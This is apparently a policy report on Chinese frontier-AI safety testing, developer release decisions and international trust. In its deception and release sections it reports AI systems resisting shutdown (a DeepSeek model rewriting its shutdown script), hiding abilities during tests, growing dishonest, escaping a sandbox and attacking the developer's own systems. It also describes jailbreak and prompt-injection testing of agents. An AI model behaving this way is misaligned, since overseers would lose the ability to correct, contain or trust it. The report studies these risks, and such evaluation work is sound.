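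People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts at the first task, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers worded their requests in more advanced ways, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted 53.7% of malicious requests to rewrite code. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

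The 9.5% figure understates a persistent user's chance of getting a harmful program. If each attempt independently had a 9.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.905^10 ≈ 0.63).

The Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could carry out attacks themselves. In its benchmark, PACEbench, a model works in a sandbox with ordinary security tools and must find a hidden piece of text that proves it broke in. The 2026 version has 32 tests at four levels. Seventeen involve a single flawed computer, seven involve several computers, usually a mix of flawed and sound ones, five require a chain of break-ins, and three include a firewall. The model gets up to five attempts at each test and passes if one succeeds. A model that succeeded in only 20% of attempts would therefore pass about two-thirds of the time, which is reasonable because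 an attacker can also try again.

The four levels count for 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the total. Liu and colleagues give scores for ten of the 13 models, where 1 would mean that the model passed everything:

| Model | Single flaw | Several computers | Chained attack | Firewall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
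| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Claude exploited ten of the 17 single flaws and Grok only one. The models did worse when they had to work out which computers were vulnerable, because they got stuck investigating ones that weren't. None completed the hardest chained attack, which required breaking into one network and using that access to reach another.

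Liu and colleagues write in the report that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives three models one success each. The laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, makes an exception for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the laboratory lists MiniMax-M2.1, one of the three, as a standard model. The claim that no model succeeded may be left over from the original PACEbench study, in which all seven models failed against firewalls. Removing the three successes would not change the order of the models, but it would lower GPT-5.2's score by almost a quarter.

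The text also names Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although two others scored lower. Seven pass-or-fail tests can only produce scores that are multiples of one seventh (about 0.14). The published scores at that level include 0.05 and 0.37, so the team must have counted something smaller than a whole test, perhaps individual computers.

These mistakes don't overturn the main results, and readers can find them only because the laboratory published its scoring rule and each model's scores. Outsiders can't check CAICT's coding results this way without knowing which model got which grade.

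According to Concordia AI, the best score on a test of knowledge about cyberattacks rose from 68.9 to 88.0 over the year to the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting flaws, and from 25 to 40 on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises that the Shanghai AI Lab also uses.

Results of this kind go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues reported that the models available in January 2026 could not handle firewalls or long attacks. By the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

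The Shanghai team also tested a defence in which one AI agent attacks a system and another repairs it, over several rounds. A repair counted only if the attack then failed and the service still worked. According to the web summary, the stronger models were repairing at least 90% of the flaws by the fifth round.

### Biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, what they knew about dangerous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused inappropriate requests for that knowledge. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. It declined to go further without a more detailed study of how someone might use a model to cause harm, which the 2026 update did not provide.

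In Concordia AI's tests, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological procedures. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model scored 71.5, against 79 for people. The Shanghai AI Lab had tested o4-mini on similar work a few months earlier. These results do not show that a beginner with a model's help could make a pathogen. Making one also takes practical skill, equipment and materials, which a written test cannot measure.

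Concordia used two benchmarks to test whether models refuse harmful questions about biology. On one, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, compared with only 15% of the models on the other. An evaluator who ran only the first benchmark would have had a much better impression of the industry's safeguards. In chemistry, 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions, and refusal rates had hardly improved in a year.

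High refusal rates are less reassuring when a model has open weights, because users can train it to stop refusing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open models should set lower warning thresholds than developers who control access. They note that modifying and running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

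None of the programmes lists nuclear weapons as a subject it has tested. CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 does not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Concordia AI found surprising because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of the subject. Secrecy may explain part of the gap. The questions and correct answers for a serious nuclear test could help someone build a weapon, and the Americans run theirs in a Top Secret environment. Chinese nuclear specialists could be doing the same without publishing anything, though the public programmes give no sign of it.

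### Deception, persuasion and loss of control

The tests look for behaviour that might lead to a model's escape, since evaluators can't wait for one to happen. The Shanghai AI Lab tests whether a model makes statements that contradict what it believes, hides its abilities during a test or copies itself to another machine without supervision. Most of the models it tested in 2025 were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

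Liu and colleagues then studied how dishonesty develops. When 1% to 5% of the data used for further training was flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. The team also found that some agents learned unsafe shortcuts as they built up their own memories and tools, and that reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Agents that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

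In the persuasion tests, between 82.2% and 98.8% of attempts, depending on the model, moved the other party's opinion in the intended direction, but any movement above zero counted as a success. The new experiments also mostly tested models persuading other models, so they don't show that people would be equally easy to persuade. The laboratory then trained models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour, and reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62%.

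Concordia AI relies more on measures of honesty. On one benchmark, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of models scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or intentions. This is sensible, but lying in a conversation is very different from an agent taking over a server, and an honest model could still do damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

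According to AI Safety in China, safeguards against misuse were improving by the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. CAICT had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same companies

In July 2025, CAICT rated 11 of the 15 coding models it tested as medium or high risk. The same month, the Shanghai AI Lab reported that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Both sets included models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The results are compatible, since a model may readily write harmful code for a user and still be unable to carry out an attack alone. But a regulator who saw only the summaries would get opposite impressions of the same companies.

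Results for foreign models conflict in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were the best attackers in the Shanghai AI Lab's 2026 tests. A few months earlier, Concordia AI had rated the Claude and GPT families consistently low-risk in all four areas, because its index also gives credit for safeguards. Claude and GPT were the only families that always scored above 80 on a test of 31 methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

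The better measure depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of Claude and GPT reach them through the company's computers, where the safeguards stay in place, so it makes sense to count those safeguards. For open models, the Shanghai approach is closer to what a malicious user could achieve. Concordia found that open and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, but its scores probably overstate the safety of the open ones.

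Readers can't tell from the publications how much the evaluators disagree, because CAICT withholds most models' names and the programmes often test different versions of a model. GLM-4.7, for example, was released months after CAICT's coding tests, so its PACEbench score is little guide to the GLM models that CAICT graded.

### Certificates and conflicts of interest

Companies take part in CAICT's assessments voluntarily. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, CAICT invited companies to register for tests planned for June and July 2026 and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The categories included coding models, smartphones and platforms for developing models. CAICT recruits participants through its AI Industry Alliance, which helps to explain why it has updated its results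 more regularly than other Chinese evaluators.

A company can show the certificate to customers, but it can stay away if it expects to do badly, so voluntary tests tend to make an industry look better than it is. Suppose 20 companies have one model each, and half of the models are safe. If eight companies with safe models register but only two with unsafe models do, 80% of the tested models will be safe, compared with 50% of all models.

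Anonymity makes it easier for companies to cooperate, and CAICT has used it to publish some unflattering findings. But customers can't avoid the two high-risk coding models without knowing their names. Withholding the names protected the companies' reputations, though CAICT could have run all 15 models without the developers' consent because they were open.

Anonymous results can also be hard to interpret. ChinAI quotes CAICT's finding that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 showed a "200% surge" in harmful output when testers tried to provoke it. The rate therefore tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less worrying than one from 20% to 60%.

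CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. They found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning processes and called this a new type of content security risk. The finding would be more relevant to the CAC than to someone concerned about weapons. CAICT observes that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks.

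The Shanghai AI Lab has a different conflict of interest, because it both builds and tests models. Its engineers know how models work and fail, which helps them design tests. But neither of its reports lists any of its own models among those tested. The lab may have left them out to avoid evaluating itself, or because they were not close enough to the frontier. Either way, another institution would have to test them. The lab also measures how well its own defences work, so another team should repeat those experiments.

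Concordia AI works closely with companies that build models, though it builds none itself. It wrote its November 2026 framework for open models with Z.AI, and three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI. Z.AI could explain what a developer can realistically do, and it may be more willing to follow a framework it helped write. But Concordia also publishes risk ratings of leading developers, and a harsh rating could lead a partner to stop working with it.

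The framework does not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is a defensible reading of the research, though it also suits a company that releases open models. But published weights are hard to recall or correct, which would matter even more if a model escaped human control.

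### When duplication is useful

Suppose one evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If a second evaluator has the same chance and works independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if the second evaluator runs the same questions in the same way, it will probably miss the same things, and the chance that both miss the ability will stay close to 30%.

Outside researchers have found the kind of problem that standard question sets can miss. A Peking University group found that one short, harmless phrase could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping. Concordia AI's two biology benchmarks also show how much results can depend on the choice of questions.

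Duplicate tests can serve as replication only if evaluators name the exact model version they tested, publish enough of their method for others to repeat it, and explain any differences in their results. CyBench would be an easy place to start because Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab both use it and could publish their scores for the same models side by side. The two wrote a risk framework together, so adding a third team would make the comparison more convincing. CAICT could also name the models in its coding results, at least after giving the developers time to fix the problems.

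The new MIIT benchmark is harder to justify. If its 31 risks are the ones in the filing standard, a company might answer similar questions about content for the CAC's test, a CAICT certificate and the new assessment, without anyone learning much more about weapons or loss of control. Regulators have proposed mutual recognition of test results for agents. Extending it to chatbots could free some of the engineers involved to work on neglected subjects.

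CAICT and the institute sponsoring the new benchmark both belong to MIIT, which could tell one of them to stop, so bargaining among equal ministries cannot easily explain why they are building such similar tests. MIIT may want them to compete, or it may not mind the overlap as long as both attract companies and influence standards. Rivalry with the CAC could still have encouraged MIIT to build its own version of the filing test. But part of the duplication in Chinese AI testing arises within a single ministry, and deciding which ministry should lead would not remove it.

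## Whether evaluators see models before release

Most of the published Chinese tests examined models that anyone could already use. No agency publishes a list of the unreleased models it has examined, so the best evidence on whether outsiders see models earlier is how developers behave. In the second half of 2026, several companies delayed or restricted their strongest models because of what they could do. The companies presented these decisions as their own, and no Chinese state evaluator is publicly known to have tested any of the models first.

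### A count of safety disclosures

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of the releases had a published safety result that readers could match to a specific model. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had such a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for that particular model.

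The count includes only published tests, so it misses private ones. Some private tests certainly took place, because a company has to test a public chatbot before launch under the CAC's filing process. The company then sends the results to the regulator. CAICT withholds the names of most models it tests, so readers can't match those results to a release. A company may also have shown a model to a security agency without disclosing it.

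The nine early results don't establish outside access either. The count would include a release whose developer tested its own model and printed the score in the launch document, but would miss a model that an outside evaluator tested before release and reported on privately. Outsiders could therefore have examined more or fewer than nine models in advance.

The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. Suppose a company releases a powerful model along with nine smaller versions, and publishes a thorough test of only the powerful one. Its disclosure rate would be 10%, even though it had tested the model most likely to be dangerous. The period begins in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere tested for extreme risks. And without a matching count for American companies, the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less.

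### Four decisions about strong models

Individual releases reveal more about who tested a model and who could have stopped it.

| Model or policy | Order of release | Known testers | Chinese state body involved | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Weights about two weeks after launch | Z.AI and selected security partners | None known | Z.AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Weights 12 days after launch | Moonshot | None known | Moonshot |
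| DeepSeek's risk policy (December 2026) | Separate approval for online service and weights | DeepSeek | None known | DeepSeek's ethics committee for stronger models |
| MiniMax M4 (December 2026) | Online service first, weights promised | MiniMax | Unclear: some research institutions get restricted abilities | MiniMax |

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.AI tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

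On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws and did not intend it to improve so much at exploiting them. Testing a finished model is therefore a much better guide to its abilities than the developer's plans for it.

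The delay only partly restricted access. The same article, written while the weights for GLM-5.3 were still due, lists subscription plans and prices for the model, so paying customers could apparently use it on Z.AI's computers. Z.AI had also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Before Z.AI confirmed what Flash was, users of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, had been trying it under the name Ox Alpha. An evaluator with a right to test models "before release" would need to know whether such an anonymous trial counts as a release.

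Z.AI announced the delay and its approximate length at the same time. This suggests it expected the partners' findings to improve the safeguards, and had more or less decided to publish the weights whatever the partners found. The partners could presumably have asked for more time, but Z.AI did not have to agree.

Moonshot took its main precaution earlier, during training. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The released model was still much more capable at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

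Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, was sending it prompts through the company's programming interface that day. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In the 12 days between, a Chinese evaluator could have tested the model as an ordinary customer. It could not have removed the safeguards or trained the model further, which criminals could do once they had the weights. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese institute tested the model in that period, or whether Moonshot would have waited for the results before releasing the weights.

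### DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's M4

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that DeepSeek clears for online service will need a separate approval before the company publishes its weights. The fullest account comes from 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, which describes three grades that DeepSeek assigns separately in each area of risk:

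- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after the usual safety evaluations.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must also compare its risks with "red lines", apply strict safeguards and get internal approval.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is below the red line by an adequate margin.

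If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The company records the safety margin internally, so outsiders can't check whether it is adequate.

These grades can also change when the model doesn't. Suppose DeepSeek's new model scores 62 on a hacking test and the strongest open model scores 60. The new model is L2. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's becomes L1 in that area and no longer needs the committee's approval. This makes some sense, because a model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. But if every developer used the same rule, each release would relax the standard for the next, and nobody would be responsible for the total increase in danger. The red lines could prevent this if they were fixed,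 but DeepSeek requires models to be compared with them only at L2 and L3.

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee approves the release of L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calls its systemic risk management policy an internal framework. The Chinese government has influence by other routes, since it took part in a recent DeepSeek funding round. But the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

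Outside researchers influenced DeepSeek's policy, which refers to red lines from the second version of the framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The companies and the lab therefore share some standards, even though the lab has no part in the decision. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's online safeguards, and in 12% with them. DeepSeek may have written most of the policy before it saw this result.

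MiniMax faced similar problems with M4, which is larger than most of its competitors, with 2.74 trillion parameters according to MiniMax (2026). *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026) reported on 4 December that people could use M4 only through MiniMax's own services and interface. The company had promised to release the weights soon but had not published them or their licence.

*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax found during training and testing that its M4 model broke some modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weaknesses. M4 could also combine several flaws to escape a sandbox, gain greater privileges on an outside computer and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened those systems and restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version.

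MiniMax plans to offer the restricted abilities to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions". It has not named them, but they could include one of the evaluators in this field, since many Chinese research institutions belong to the state. Permission to use an ability for research does not give an institution a say in the release.

M4's ability to escape a sandbox also means that giving evaluators access shortly before launch may be too late. To catch an escape during training, an evaluator would have to inspect the training environment or get reports of incidents as they happened. None of the four companies is known to have given a Chinese state body that kind of access.

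### Why open weights make early access matter more

A developer can add a filter to a closed model or withdraw the model, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights, as Z.AI acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the value of early testing. Suppose a dangerous model would stay in use for 24 months, an outside test takes six weeks, and the test has a 70% chance of finding the danger. Suppose also that the developer always acts on the result. The expected number of months in which people can misuse the model is:

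| Type of model | Test starts at launch | Test ends before launch | Months saved by testing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 24 = 8.25 | 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 | About 1 |
| Open weights | 24 | 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 | About 17 |

The figures are invented. A late test of an open model still has some use, because it can warn people who need to defend against the model. But if the dangers are otherwise similar, an evaluator with time for only a few early tests should generally use them on open models.

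The evaluator would also need a different kind of access, because safeguards on the developer's servers don't apply when others run the published weights on their own computers. DeepSeek's policy therefore requires tests without those safeguards for every model whose weights the company intends to publish. Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, adds that thorough evaluation may require earlier versions saved during training, data on the model's internal activity and details of its architecture. Z.AI's security partners may have had some of this access, but the company described it only in general terms.

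After release, open weights make outside testing easier, including for foreign governments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that the model could not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. CAISI also drew on 31 publicly known attacks to test whether attackers could hijack agents based on GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Z.AI had reported no results of its own for this risk.

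Government testers have examined Chinese frontier models after release, and foreign governments ran some of the best-documented tests. The results can help users choose safeguards and help developers improve the next version, but a Chinese regulator that waited for this kind of evidence would be too late to stop the release.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by CAICT's AI Industry Alliance. AI Frontiers reports that these closely resembled the commitments developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit that May. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including thresholds beyond which they would not release a model.

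CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, with more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was absent from this second round. In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy among signatories outside China.

Much less is known about compliance with the two Chinese rounds. SemiAnalysis's count is some evidence of poor transparency, but it includes several years before anyone signed, so it isn't a compliance rate. A company could carry out the tests it promised without publishing anything. CAICT is well placed to check, because it organised the first round and has engineers who could ask each company for its test records. It has published no company-by-company assessment, and it may fear that companies would leave the alliance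 if it did.

DeepSeek stayed out of the 2025 round, yet by December 2026 it had published thresholds much like those the Seoul signatories had promised, which suggests that a signature is a poor guide to what a company will do. 刘 cautions that it remains to be seen whether companies will enforce such policies when safety conflicts with profit. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish an L3 model that its own committee considers too dangerous.

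The promises give an evaluator something to cite. CAICT could ask a signatory to show how it had tested a model, and the company would find it awkward to reply that its safety testing didn't concern CAICT. But that awkwardness is a weak deterrent for a company hoping to release its model a few weeks before its rivals.

### Voluntary access in the United States

American evaluators have more documented access but also depend on developers' consent. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by 5 May 2026, when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI, CAISI found weaknesses that the companies then fixed.

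President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Yao (2026) explains in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* that the government refined the framework at a meeting with companies on 4 August. Press accounts indicated that it would cover only closed models that have leading capabilities and pose risks to national security. Open-weight models would in principle fall outside it.

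Copying this arrangement would not solve China's problem, because the exemption for open-weight models would cover most of the models in question. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's models all have open weights or were due to have them. Yao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks the Americans exempted open models partly because testing is harder to organise once people have downloaded and modified them. Yao also points to American companies' interest in keeping developers around the world on American open models. The difficulty of testing models after release is a good reason to test them beforehand, when a single company still holds the weights.

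Companies can face considerable pressure to take part in "voluntary" testing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A company that hopes for government contracts has good reason to cooperate, and Yao suggests that early testing may serve as a credential for such work. Chinese agencies have similar leverage, since the state buys AI services, invests in developers and helps supply them with computing power.

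Forbes compares the American agreements with China's filing process because both governments want to see a model before the public does. The comparison is fair on timing, but the American tests focus on national security, while the Chinese filing test focuses on content. Neither arrangement lets an evaluator block an open-weight release because the model has a dangerous ability. China has no publicly known equivalent of CAISI's agreements, though a Chinese institute could sign similar ones without a new law.

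### Rivalry, secrecy or lack of demand

The companies' conduct suggests that bargaining among agencies is a poor explanation for the lack of such agreements. CAICT could ask Z.AI for two weeks with a model, and Z.AI could agree, without the CAC's approval. CAICT has already persuaded 17 companies to sign commitments and gets many to register for its tests. If agencies were fighting over access, companies would probably also complain about several requests for the same model, but the published accounts of these releases mention no such requests.

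Rivalry could still discourage access indirectly. A company that gives one agency an unreleased model may worry that the others will want it too, or will ask why they were left out. MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud for being late to tell it about the Log4j flaw. There is also no rule on which agency a company should tell first if a test finds something alarming. A cautious company might therefore find it simplest not to tell anyone.

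Commercial secrecy partly explains the pattern. An unreleased model can be worth billions of yuan, and the Shanghai AI Lab, the most capable evaluator of extreme risks, also builds models. A developer might reasonably refuse to show its architecture to a competitor. But secrecy should be a smaller obstacle for companies that plan to publish their weights within weeks, and their models most need early testing. Z.AI evidently found partners it could trust. An evaluator could also reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's premises, as long as the developer did not control the tests.

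Lack of demand best fits the evidence, at least until the summer of 2026. According to conversations in Shanghai reported by Graylin and colleagues, leading laboratories still treated safety mainly as compliance that July. They already found the government's rules burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. If regulators don't ask about weapons or runaway agents, a company that sees safety as compliance has little reason to invite anyone to test for them.

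These were conversations at one conference, and the people who spoke had their own interests. Several argued that American chip restrictions harmed safety by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. That may be true, but it is also a convenient argument for ending the restrictions. MiniMax says it uses 30% to 40% of its research and development computing power for reinforcement learning and evaluation combined. Most of this evaluation probably measures performance, so a chip shortage alone does not explain why companies neglect testing for dangerous abilities.

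Some developers also have little regard for Chinese evaluators. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a researcher who trained agents and took some cues on safety from Western groups such as METR, an American evaluator. Another said that people did not consider Chinese benchmarks reliable. Two researchers may not be typical of the industry, but a company that shared their views would see little benefit in giving a Chinese institute early access.

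Demand has grown since then. Xi's speech in July and TC260's third framework in September gave companies reason to expect stricter rules, and the policies of DeepSeek and MiniMax followed within five months. The companies may have acted partly to influence those rules, or because their own tests frightened them. In November the Party's main theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Jacquesthibs still has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. If so, they may want help with hackers sooner than with loss of control.

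The state may also want to see unreleased models for other reasons. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports that officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders said the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI, with simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

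If companies needed a licence before uploading model weights, the state could examine the weights first. However, the ministry in charge has had no part in testing AI and would mainly consider whether foreigners should have the technology. It could ask CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab to check for dangerous abilities at the same time. The CAC, MIIT and the security ministries would then have something concrete to argue about, and their rivalry might explain whether evaluators see models before release better than it has so far.

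## Whether foreign governments would trust Chinese test results

Even if a Chinese institute tested a model weeks before its release, foreign governments might not believe that its findings were honest. They would consider how the institute works and whether anyone behind it can speak for the Chinese government. China's rivalry with the United States would also affect their judgement, and settling disputes among Chinese agencies would not end that rivalry.

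### What makes a result credible

An evaluator earns trust most easily if it is independent of the developer and loses nothing by reporting a bad result. It should publish its methods, and other laboratories should get similar results when they repeat the tests. It has to protect secrets, including the developer's designs and any dangerous knowledge the tests reveal. If a result calls for action, the evaluator or its parent body must be able to say what the Chinese government will do.

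For the most serious tests, openness conflicts with the need for secrecy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 podcast, Sheehan says that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also help someone build that ability. He still thinks China and the United States could share fairly general information. For example, they might compare how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, without exchanging the test questions.

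The main Chinese bodies have different weaknesses:

| Body | Independence from developers | Methods and results others can check | Protection of secrets | Ability to speak for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Builds models itself | Publishes scoring rules and named models' scores | No public record with unreleased models | None |
| CAICT | Recruits companies and gives them certificates | Withholds most models' names | Keeps companies anonymous | Only through MIIT |
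| Concordia AI | Works with developers | Uses mainly existing benchmarks | No known access to classified material | None |
| CAC | Relies on companies' own tests | Publishes the standard but not the results | Holds companies' reports | Yes, on regulation |
| CnAISDA | Runs no tests | – | – | Represents China in talks, but cannot commit any agency |

An institute may also be independent of developers but not of the state. The Chinese government took part in a DeepSeek funding round, so a state institute that criticised a DeepSeek model would be criticising a company its own government had invested in. American testers face a similar suspicion, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American companies.

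### Who has represented China

Foreign officials have met a different part of the Chinese state at each major meeting on AI risk.

| Meeting | Chinese lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister at MOST | China signed a declaration supporting shared research on frontier safety |
| Geneva, May 2024 | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | An exchange of views with the United States |
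| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | CnAISDA's launch at a side event |
| New York, September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | A first AI dialogue within trade talks |

The changes partly reflect the hosts' choices. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed their invitation to Bletchley Park came at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at the level of leaders. Wu, a former AI scientist, suited a meeting about technical risks. Zhang is far more senior and oversees MIIT, and the Paris summit gave more attention to the economy. The Asia Society names a MOST vice-minister rather than Zhang as China's representative in Paris, but both may well have attended.

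The Geneva meeting was the first official dialogue on AI between the two governments. No second round followed. The Asia Society mainly blames the use of generalist diplomats and White House staff instead of institutions with technical knowledge and authority. But Sheehan lists MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT in the Chinese delegation, along with the Party's foreign affairs commission. Chinese regulators therefore attended, although neither account mentions a testing institute such as CAICT.

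Politics is a simpler explanation. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the second round of talks never made it onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Julian Gewirtz, who had worked on China policy in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety at the time. Better-qualified delegates could hardly have kept the talks going if the American government didn't want them.

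China has also remained outside the international network of AI safety institutes since the network first met in November 2024. DigiChina found that this absence kept China at least partly out of important technical work. Just before that meeting, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in which they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Such exercises show testers how small differences in method change a score. A Chinese institute that does not take part cannot easily show that its scores are comparable to those of other institutes.

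### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society argues that a government needs five assets to negotiate seriously about frontier models: people who can evaluate them, authority over national security, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomatic coordination, and access to the top leadership. Neither China nor the United States has combined all five. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which specialists usually lack the power to give orders, while the agencies with that power lack specialists and have often not used it as part of any wider policy.

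| Function | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT | CAISI, Energy Department laboratories |
| National security | MSS, police, military | National Security Agency, cyber agencies |
| Industrial policy | NDRC, MIIT | Commerce Department |
| Diplomacy | Foreign and commerce ministries | State Department, Treasury |
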